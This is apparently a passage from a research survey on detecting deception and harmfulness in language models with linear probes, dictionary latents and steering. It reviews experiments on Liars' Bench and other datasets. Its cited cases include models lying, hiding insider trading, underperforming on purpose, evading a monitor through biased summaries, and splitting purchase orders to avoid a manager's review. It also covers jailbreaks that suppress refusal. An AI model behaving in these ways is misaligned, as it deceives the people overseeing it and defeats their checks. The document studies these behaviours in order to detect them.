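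**Sycophancy.** A sycophantic model changes its answer to agree with the user. This is close to what Natarajan and colleagues call backstabbing, but whether it is deception depends on why the answer changed. The model may still hold its first belief, the user may have persuaded it, or it may never have had a settled belief. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) recorded models' answers to neutral questions, then asked the same questions again under pressure. They first labelled an answer sycophantic if it had moved towards the user's opinion. But a hint sometimes changed answers at random, and this method counted the random changes towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. When GPT-5 rechecked the labels across all their settings with fuller information, about a quarter changed.

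**False explanations.** Hopkins and colleagues also gave models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, followed by a question in which it marked a wrong one. When asked how best to record data on fish populations, the model picked the starred answer, a graph, instead of the correct one, a chart. It explained that a graph suits comparisons of quantities and didn't mention the star. The explanation is false, but it is a lie only if the star's role in deciding the answer was information available to the model as it wrote the explanation. Otherwise the model was confabulating, as people do when they give a sincere but wrong reason for a choice.

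Suppose an agent replies "I didn't delete the file" in two runs, and the statement is true in one and false in the other. The wording alone cannot distinguish them. Natarajan and colleagues' training data come close to this case. They supplied the same factual statement after an honest instruction and after a dishonest one, and trained probes on the activations. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not use whether the statement turned out true. Any difference in the activations must come from the instruction, so a probe can detect more than the wording. But the researchers chose the statement, so the model never decided to deceive anyone.

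### Reflexes and plans

A false statement can mislead someone without being planned to. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead by reflex, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to time in the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. One could distinguish the dog's behaviour from the poker player's by checking whether it changes when the audience is sceptical. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who doesn't believe it is probably acting from habit.

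It can be hard to judge whether a model's behaviour counts as deception. One model summarised loan applications for a second model, and training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to get past the monitor or a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

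In another test, a user told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a question about viruses would help build a weapon, and asked for a single-letter answer. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. Because it disclosed this, it probably wasn't trying to deceive the user, though a more capable model might have left out the explanation.

Smith and colleagues expect by default that each reflexive kind of deception has its own mechanism. If so, no single latent would cover them all, and a detector for planned deception might miss reflexive deception even when it works as intended. Reflexive deception may also need a different response from planned deception. They argue that developers can often measure and reduce sycophancy through ordinary testing, whereas a model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever it recognises a test.

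### The topic and the act

A latent for the topic of deception would activate on an honest summary of a fraud trial, even though the model that writes the summary deceives nobody. It might not activate when a model lies by writing "All the tests passed," because that sentence doesn't mention deception. This gives a clearer basis for Templeton and colleagues' warning about deception latents in Claude.

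The two do overlap when a model states in its written reasoning that it intends to mislead the user. These cases are usually easy to label. But if every deceptive example contains an explicit plan, a detector can do well by recognising talk of deception. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers could not then tell a deception detector from a detector of *verbalised* deception, and the unspoken kind may become more important as models improve.

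### Deception as a relation

A more basic difficulty is that whether a statement is a lie depends on whether it matches the speaker's belief. Let $b$ be 1 if the agent believes it deleted the file and −1 if it believes it didn't. Let $s$ be 1 if the agent says it deleted the file and −1 if it denies it. The reply is honest when $b \times s = 1$ and a lie when $b \times s = -1$.

| Belief $b$ | Statement $s$ | Reply |
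|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Honest admission |
| −1 | −1 | Honest denial |
| 1 | −1 | False denial |
| −1 | 1 | False confession |

Suppose the activations contain one direction for $b$, another for $s$, and no other useful information. On a graph of $b$ against $s$, the line joining the two honest cases crosses the line joining the two lies at the centre, so no single latent or linear probe can separate the honest cases from the lies, by the convex-hull condition of Zhang and colleagues. If the four cases are equally common, every linear probe on these two directions has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A linear probe can detect lies in general only if the model also represents the mismatch between $b$ and $s$.

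A test that includes only runs in which the agent deleted the file would hide this, because every denial in those runs is a lie and every admission is honest. A probe that reads only $s$ would then have a perfect AUROC, but in use it would also flag every truthful denial. Even a real mismatch signal would fire on play-acting, because deception also depends on what the speaker intends the listener to believe.

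*Thoughts on solving deep deception* points out that an agent can also mislead people without ever thinking about how to deceive them. For example, an agent whose job is to get parts delivered quickly might notice that large orders take longer, look for a way around the delay, and find that splitting orders works. The delay comes from a manager who reviews every order above $1,000. The agent places twelve orders of $900, and the manager still believes that nobody has made a large purchase.

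Noticing patterns, splitting up tasks and trying another route are useful habits that developers want to keep. The agent may represent the manager only as a source of delay, in which case a detector for thoughts about deceiving people would find nothing. By Smith and colleagues' definition, this isn't strategic deception, because the agent never tried to create a false belief, but the manager would still want to know about it.

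A model that plans to deceive needs information about what is true and what the listener will believe to choose a useful falsehood, keep its story consistent and adjust it when the listener becomes suspicious. That information has to be somewhere in the model's activations or written reasoning, so researchers could look for it even if no latent stands for deception itself.

But honest communication uses the same information. A teacher who corrects a student's mistake also keeps track of the truth and the student's false belief. A model may also not represent this information in the same form in every case. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each attack by searching through possible moves, without any internal representation of "discovered attack". They don't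 expect language models to work quite this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause.

Smith and colleagues also consider asking a model follow-up questions and checking whether it believes its answers. This could catch some misleading truths, because a model that is asked directly may have to either admit the truth or lie. But it depends on asking the right question. If the manager asks the purchasing agent whether it placed any order above $1,000, the agent can truthfully answer no.

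## At which level detectors find deception

Researchers can build a deception detector without settling what deception is, as long as they choose a category for it to detect. Since 2025 they have tried broad, narrow and mixed categories, mostly on open models whose activations they can read.

### Liars' Bench

Many of these experiments use Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

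| Dataset | How the model comes to lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | It follows an instruction to lie about facts |
| Convincing game | It has to convince the user of something untrue about itself, such as that it is human |
| Insider trading | As a simulated trader, it hides its use of inside information |
| Harm-pressure choice | It picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it can answer |
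| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing the answer to such a question |
| Gender secret | After fine-tuning, it knows the user's gender and denies knowing it |
| Soft trigger | After fine-tuning, it answers falsely when a trigger appears, such as a greeting |

Some of the labels are doubtful. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports errors in the harm-pressure labels and evidence that models fine-tuned to lie may not believe the claims they deny.

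On most of these datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs did little better than chance at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests. On the knowledge reports, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored the honest answers above the lies.

### Sixteen narrow probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on the same statements after an honest and a dishonest instruction, so they could make a probe narrower just by rewriting the instruction. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and choices of tokens. Performance depended mostly on the instruction pair, which explained 70.6% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor,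 and on Gemma they tried only three layers.

They then tested the probes on ten datasets, five from MASK and the rest from Liars' Bench and earlier work. A probe trained with the general instruction to be honest or deceptive had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a few examples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Picking the best narrow probe separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

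The last figure is a ceiling because each probe was picked after its score on the same data was known. An operator can't pick this way, because they don't know in advance which kind of deception the next reply will contain. The best of many scores is also partly luck. The smallest dataset has 27 deceptive and 27 honest replies. If sixteen probes all had a true AUROC of 0.7 on a set that size, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.83 by chance. The real errors are correlated, since every probe scores the same replies, so luck adds less than this.

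Some of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also had a model write honest and deceptive replies for each of the sixteen types. For eight types, the probe for that type ranked among the top three, compared with three types expected by chance. For twelve types, it beat the general probe. But the gain varies between datasets. On the convincing game, the general probe already scored 0.984. On MASK questions about well-known facts, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, and this dataset accounts for about 30% of the total gain.

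In one example, a prompt gave the model the role of a Boeing spokesperson and asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully. The general probe flagged the answer, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may flag a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

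Some of the sixteen probes overlap in what they detect. The probes for white lies, exaggeration, evasion, tricks, false alarms and forgery formed one group, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.85. The probes for overt lies, bluffs, concealment, impersonation, partial truths and dishonesty under pressure formed a looser group, with an average of 0.53. The useful level could therefore be somewhere between "deception" and "white lie". But these groups differ from the categories people would draw, since white lies are grouped with forgery and not with overt lies. The probe for counterfeits, or made-up sources, fitted no group, although its definition is very close to that of forgery.

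### Training on some kinds and testing on others

Changing the instruction also changes the wording of the training data, so it isn't a clean test of breadth. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, exaggeration, omission, or a mixture of all three, and tested them at two layers on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. If broader training helped a probe detect what all deception has in common, the mixture should have done best on unfamiliar lies. But it was never the best training set, and at the earlier layer it had the lowest average score.

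No narrow kind was consistently best either. At the earlier layer, the best of the three kinds was exaggeration for the convincing game, fabrication for the harm-pressure choices and omission for the knowledge reports. At the later layer, fabrication was best for the convincing game. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant. The mixture also contained only about a third as many examples of each kind, so its performance may have been hurt by having fewer examples of each kind as well as by its breadth.

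Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?", which makes a more flexible detector than a probe. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, trained on half the types of lie and tested on the rest. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't help with new types.

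The detectors that did transfer worked on deception that was similar on the surface to what they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied they could make drawings from text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. One explanation Hopkins and colleagues give is that the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, such as the star beside an option, in which case training can't teach it to report that cause.

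But Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on the broad question with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. Some of the transcripts were easy to classify because the instructions in the debate scenarios openly told the model to lie. A model that reads only the transcript also can't detect a false "I don't know" unless it can determine whether the other model could have answered.

### General and specific truth directions

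Poor transfer between kinds of lie could mean that the model has no general representation of lying, or only that the training data led the probe to a narrower representation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that directions of every degree of generality coexist in a model. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements about definitions, real-world facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also used three existing tests of dishonesty (insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play) and two datasets of their own.

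One of these datasets covers sycophantic lying. The model answers a science question, then is asked it again with a note from a supposed expert saying which answer they prefer. The case counts as lying if the expert prefers a different answer and the model switches to it, and as honest if the expert prefers the model's original answer and the model keeps it. In the other dataset, the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. That label is debatable, since few people would call a true statement a lie just because someone had asked for a false one.

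Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on both new datasets. A probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, but that training on one kind of statement fails to find it.

A probe can detect several kinds of deception without finding anything they share. Suppose false statements differ from true ones by 3 units along one direction, sycophantic replies differ from honest ones by 3 units along a perpendicular direction, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe trained on either kind has an AUROC of 0.98 on that kind and 0.5 on the other. A probe that points halfway between the two directions has an AUROC of 0.93 on both. With ten unrelated kinds, averaging the directions would give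 only 0.75, so it works less well as kinds are added, unless each kind is very well separated. Probes transfer between the five kinds of statement, so those clearly share something. For sycophancy, the joint probe could be partly such an average, which wouldn't help detect a kind of lie it wasn't trained on.

**Comparing directions.** Two probes can point in quite different directions and still give almost the same scores. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weight on a direction that barely varies has little effect. Ying and colleagues therefore compare two probes $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$ with a covariance-weighted cosine:

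$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, which measures how much they vary in each direction. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that they nearly oppose each other. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83.

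Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one worked on the other, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The fit is this close partly because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the target dataset is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well. The weighted cosine shows that truth directions for different subjects are related, but it can't predict transfer to an unknown kind of lie, because it needs a probe already trained on that kind.

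**Erasing directions.** To look for directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the probe's direction, with length 1, removal replaces each activation $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$$

The next probe can't use $\mathbf{v}$, because every activation now has a component of zero along it. The first direction they found this way classified 85% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on the dataset, and the next few also worked on every dataset. After removing these and other directions shared by several datasets, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of the resulting directions still worked well on the dataset used to find them but performed close to chance on the others.

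Ying and colleagues also erased everything a linear probe could use for one kind of statement and retrained probes on the others. The new probes still worked on their own kind and on some others but failed on the rest, so some directions must be shared by several kinds but not all. The model of shared directions they fitted to these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six of the datasets. This is only weak evidence for a middle level, because the fit penalises each group of directions once, no matter how many datasets use it. As with category utility, this kind of penalty favours sharing. The datasets also differ mainly in subject, so a direction shared by logic, ethics and definitions isn't the middle of a taxonomy of deception.

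Chat training partly explains the distance between sycophancy and other falsehoods. With slightly different probe settings, probes trained on statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B, before chat training, and 0.62 in the chat version. So the level at which a probe works can change between two versions of the same model.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to test whether that direction affects what the model does. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio between the probabilities it assigned to the right answer and to a wrong answer of the same type. On average, specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which changed the ratio itself by only about 5% and 7%. The test also suited the specific directions, most of which came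 from factual data. The specific direction for sycophancy lowered the ratio even more than the general one did, so the match between direction and test may matter more than how general the direction is.

### Deceptive personas

Al Zami and colleagues looked for a broad direction without using any labelled lies. They had models answer the same 30 questions while playing different roles, and another model checked how well they stayed in character. The deceptive roles included a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and the honest ones a fact checker and a whistleblower. Earlier work had supplied 15 of these roles. They added four that pretend not to know things and six honest counterparts. If $\mathbf{v}_p$ is the average activation for role $p$, the persona direction is the difference between the average of the 12 deceptive roles ($D$) and that of the 13 honest ones ($H$):

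$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\mathbf{v}_p-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H}\mathbf{v}_p$$

The table compares this direction with a probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer. The AUROC figures are averages over the Liars' Bench datasets available for each model, excluding the fine-tuned liars. The last column uses a threshold that flags 1% of each dataset's honest answers.

| Model | AUROC, instruction-pair probe | AUROC, persona direction | Lies the persona direction catches at 1% false alarms |
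|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.778 | 0.899 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.783 | 0.900 | 43% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.766 | 0.762 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.498 | 0.441 | 2% |

The 47% catch rate on Llama was the highest for any of the six detectors tested this way, across all four models. Where the broad direction ranks lies well, it still misses more than half of them, even at a false alarm rate that is high for most monitors. On Llama's knowledge reports, the instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

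The failure on Qwen has no clear explanation. Qwen stayed fully in character in only 28% of its answers. Different prompts raised this to 69%, but the direction still transferred worse than ordinary probes trained on single datasets.

Nearly all the lies in the knowledge reports are denials, such as "I do not know the answer." On Llama, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies with honest answers that use exactly the same sentence. These lies and honest denials respond to different questions, so even a random direction can separate them to some extent. To account for this, the researchers scored 1,000 random directions and used the score that only 2.5% of them exceeded as a baseline.

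They also built a narrower direction for knowledge. They asked the model 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial into every reply. The knowledge direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of questions.

| Model | Lies, honest denials | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
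|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78, 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494, 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 435, 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B (same opening sentence) | 34, 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

When the wording is fixed, the persona direction does no better than a good random direction, or only slightly better. On these lies, it mostly responds to how a denial sounds. The knowledge direction does better on three of the four models, though only slightly on Qwen. But it represents only what the model knows, so a monitor would have to combine it with what the reply claims. It also works less well on other lies, with an average AUROC of 0.825 across Llama's five datasets.

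Another comparison makes it less clear what the broad direction represents. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction by contrasting flattering roles, such as a cheerleader and a yes man, with blunt ones, such as a critic. None of these roles is meant to deceive. They fitted a simple classifier based on this direction to one dataset and tested it on the others. Excluding the knowledge reports, its average AUROC on Llama was 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the direction built from deceptive personas. Both directions may partly capture an eagerness to please or a promotional tone, which often accompanies lies in these datasets. Using either to detect deception could therefore produce false alarms on an honest sales pitch.

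In 27 scenarios where Llama had a reason to hide an awkward fact, adding the persona direction cut disclosure from 48% to 20%, while two random directions had little effect. So a broad direction can steer a model, though the results of Ying and colleagues might suggest otherwise. But the answers also took on the manner of the deceptive roles, which may explain the drop in disclosure.

### Lying with and without an instruction

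Many probes are trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell, but models in use usually deceive people without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt gave the model a scenario, a fact, and a question about that fact. Some prompts told the model to make things up or leave things out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a second model judged whether it had done so.

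At the layer where probes worked best, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.01. So the two settings share part of their representation, but much of it is specific to each. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception.

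The narrower distinction between fabrication, omission and honesty transferred much worse from instructed to spontaneous replies. Luikham's probe trained on instructed replies recognised 99.5% of spontaneous honest replies, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. When trained on spontaneous replies, it recognised at least 92% of each kind of instructed reply. The comparison between the broad and narrow probes isn't quite fair, because the best broad probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and the narrow one on the reply.

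For steering, the opposite choice of data worked better. Subtracting the instructed direction for omission cut the average omission score on prompts with only an incentive from 50 to 17 out of 100. Subtracting the spontaneous direction cut the score on prompts with an instruction to deceive from 80 to 40. Both directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe barely detected spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.60). A direction can therefore change whether a model deceives and still be poor at detecting deception. These results come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote.

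### Latents labelled "deception"

A team with a ready-made dictionary might skip the probe and search for latents with suitable names. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this with a game based on Secret Hitler. The model secretly leads the Fascist team, the other players ask which side it is on, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

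The researchers then used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 to examine lies from the game. Another language model had named the latents by describing what activates them. Latents for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, one at a time, and the model kept lying about its team. But turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them, so the method works for at least some topics.

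DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the latents' names and looked at many latents together. They gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and compared each latent's average activation when the model made the illegal trade and when it refused. The two groups of responses formed visibly separate clusters. But the latents that differed most stood for securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantity fields in structured data. Separating trades from refusals isn't the same as separating lies from honest replies, since a model could make the trade and openly admit it. The researchers also didn't test the clusters on new prompts, and they call their findings preliminary.

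Moustafa and colleagues tested latents on lies more directly. They trained the same probes on Gemma 2 27B's activations at one layer and on the 131,072 latents of a dictionary for that layer. These AUROC figures are for logistic regression, the standard linear probe, with the same mixed training data.

| Test set | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 |
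| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Detectors trained on the latents together did about as well as those trained on the activations, which on most of these datasets was no better than chance. Both did much better when the researchers added a question about whether the last reply was deceptive, then trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. On the convincing game, for example, each reached 0.92. The dictionary therefore keeps most of the usable signal, but dividing the activations into latents doesn't make deception easier to find in unfamiliar cases.

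### Level, label or training data

The most likely reason the "deception" latents didn't activate is that they were mislabeled. An automatic label describes the texts that activate a latent, so a latent labeled "deception" may respond to the topic rather than the act. The latents could also be at the wrong level. Each might cover only one narrow kind of deception, and absorption could then leave gaps even in a correctly labeled one. But mislabeling can't explain why probes fail on new kinds of lie, since a probe doesn't depend on a latent's label.

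For probes, the best evidence that level matters comes from Natarajan and colleagues, who gained up to 0.108 by matching a narrow probe to each dataset. Probes they trained directly on a dataset did better still, scoring 0.993 or more on nine of the ten. But a dataset fixes the topic, the prompt format and the reason for lying, as well as the kind of deception, and a probe can use any of these, so the results don't show that deception has to be found one kind at a time. The transfer from drawings to chess in the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues shows how much such similarities can matter.

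Changing the training data without changing the level helps about as much. Al Zami and colleagues trained two probes with the same broad target, one on instruction pairs and the other on 3,285 of Llama's own answers, about half of them lies, with labels for its beliefs. On Llama's five Liars' Bench datasets, the first probe had an average AUROC of 0.778 and the second 0.878. This gain of 0.100 required no knowledge of the test sets, whereas the gain of 0.108 came from choosing each probe afterwards. The two experiments used different models and datasets, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Luikham also found that replacing instructed lies with spontaneous ones improved transfer at the same level.

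Training on more varied data is a less reliable remedy. Mixing kinds of lie didn't help with unfamiliar ones in experiments by Hopkins and colleagues or by Moustafa and colleagues, but it did in those by Al Zami and colleagues. There, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all but one averaged 0.850 on the one left out. Perhaps their datasets differed in enough ways that wording or topic alone could no longer separate the lies from the honest answers.

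Poor training data therefore explains more of the failures than a poor choice of level, although none of these experiments varied the level alone. A researcher could do so by writing scenarios in which the model might tell a white lie, tell a self-serving lie, mislead with a true statement or answer honestly. The researcher would train separate probes for white lies, lies and deception, each on the same number of deceptive replies and the same honest ones, and then test them on new scenarios. One probe should still outperform the others on the new scenarios if the level matters most, while all three should get worse together if the training data matters most.

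## Harm: outcomes, requests and character

Deceptive replies are all attempts to create a false belief. Harm is a looser category, and researchers who study it in models use the word for four different things: a bad outcome, a request that could lead to one, the model's decision to refuse, and a malicious character that the model adopts. Some of these can be present without the others, as some invented exchanges show.

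| Request and reply | Bad outcome? | Harmful request? | Refusal? | Malicious character? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I poison my neighbour?" The model explains. | Likely | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| "Write something cruel about my classmate." The model declines. | Avoided | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Make an invoice for repairs I never did." The model writes it. | Likely | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
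| "Which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed?" The model declines. | Possibly, an accident the answer would have prevented | No | Yes | No |
| "How do I cook pasta?" The model suggests leaving the gas on afterwards. | Possible | No | No | Probably |

A detector of harmful requests would miss the pasta reply, and a detector of malicious characters might miss a model that helps the poisoner because it is eager to please.

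### Categories built around a consequence

Some categories, called goal-derived, exist because they serve a goal. Things to save from a burning house include children, passports and photograph albums, which have almost nothing else in common. Barsalou (1983) found that people grade members of such categories by how typical they are as readily as they grade birds or furniture, although the categories are much less established in memory. People also grade things outside the category, from unclear cases to very clear nonmembers. In goal-derived categories, the best example is often closest to an ideal rather than to the average. The ideal food for a diet has no calories, though hardly any real food meets that standard. Ideals also affect how people grade members of ordinary categories such as vegetables, so grading by an ideal doesn't by itself prove that a category is goal-derived.

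Harm fits this description fairly well. Its cases may share little besides their outcome, and people would probably grade poisoning, insults and fraud by how severe and lasting that outcome is. A fatal poisoning is close to the extreme, and a mild insult is far from it. The chemistry question has no fixed place on the scale, because the same words can come from a worried parent or a poisoner.

A request for a poison recipe is worded more like chemistry homework than like an insult. Category utility, which measures how much a category helps someone guess attributes, shows how this affects harm as a category. Suppose there are six requests, one harmful and one harmless for each of three subjects (chemistry, bookkeeping and classmates). Each subject has three attributes of its own, and a tenth attribute marks the harmful requests. With no information about a request, a person expects to guess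 9 × 5/9 + 0.5 = 5.5 of the ten attributes correctly.

| What the person learns | Expected correct guesses | Gain | Gain per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (three categories) | 9.5 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Harmful or harmless (two categories) | 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Harmful requests would need to share six attributes, instead of one, for the second grouping to score higher than the first. Narrower kinds of harm do better on this measure. Frauds usually involve money, a false claim and a victim who relies on that claim, so fraud is a more plausible basic-level category than harm.

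Training can also give harmful requests a common reply. Developers teach chat models to use similar words when refusing requests for poison, insults and false invoices, even if these requests have little else in common. We might therefore expect such models to represent refusal more uniformly than harm itself.

### A boundary that moves

The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that concepts such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice had expanded to cover both milder cases and new kinds of case, a process he called concept creep. Including milder cases would lower a monitor's threshold on a scale it already has, while including new kinds could require it to detect something absent from its probe's training data.

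Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found in seven experiments that people can expand a concept in this way when examples of it become rarer. In the first experiment, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th dot and the 351st, and this group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were told to be consistent and offered a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. When blue dots became more common, people's concept of blue narrowed.

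The last experiment is closer to a safety team's work. Eighty-four students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using other people's ratings. One ambiguous proposal was to give people an itch-causing plant and present it as a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

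As a model's traffic becomes less harmful, people who label requests for a probe could likewise start to count more borderline requests as harmful. Suppose a batch contains 300 plainly harmful requests and 100 borderline ones, and the labellers count 30% of the borderline ones as harmful, for a total of 330. A later batch contains only 60 plainly harmful requests and the same 100 borderline ones, but the labellers now count 60% of the borderline ones, for a total of 120. The reported total has fallen by 64%, although the number of plainly harmful requests has fallen by 80%.

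The drift can also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. Someone who searches long transcripts for one bad step may do the same, whereas someone who judges short requests one at a time is closer to the ethics board. In either case, mixing a fixed set of old examples into each new batch would reveal a shift in the labels.

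### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model could recognise that a request is harmful and still comply, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested this by comparing a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's own words with its activations at the last of the few tokens added to mark the end of the user's turn.

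The model's representations of harmful requests that it went on to accept lay close to those of other harmful requests at the end of the user's words, but close to those of accepted harmless requests at the end of the added tokens. The first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will accept it.

Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so the two can't be distinguished by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm. They used "Certainly" as the answer for yes, so identifying a request as harmful required the word that normally begins a compliant answer. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal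 direction generally left it at "No".

Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to flag unsafe text.

A second line of evidence comes from models whose weights were edited to remove refusal. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions for harmful requests in 12 small models, using 100 examples of each class. The AUROC averaged 0.982 and differed by at most 0.003 between the edited models and the ordinary chat versions.

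The same experiments show that a large angle between two directions can come from how the researcher extracted the activations. A direction fitted to the largest activations across a request lay about 73 degrees from one fitted to the last token of the prompt. Yet each separated harmful from harmless requests well, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, even on activations extracted by the other method. The test with the reversed answer is therefore better evidence for two concepts than the angle between the directions.

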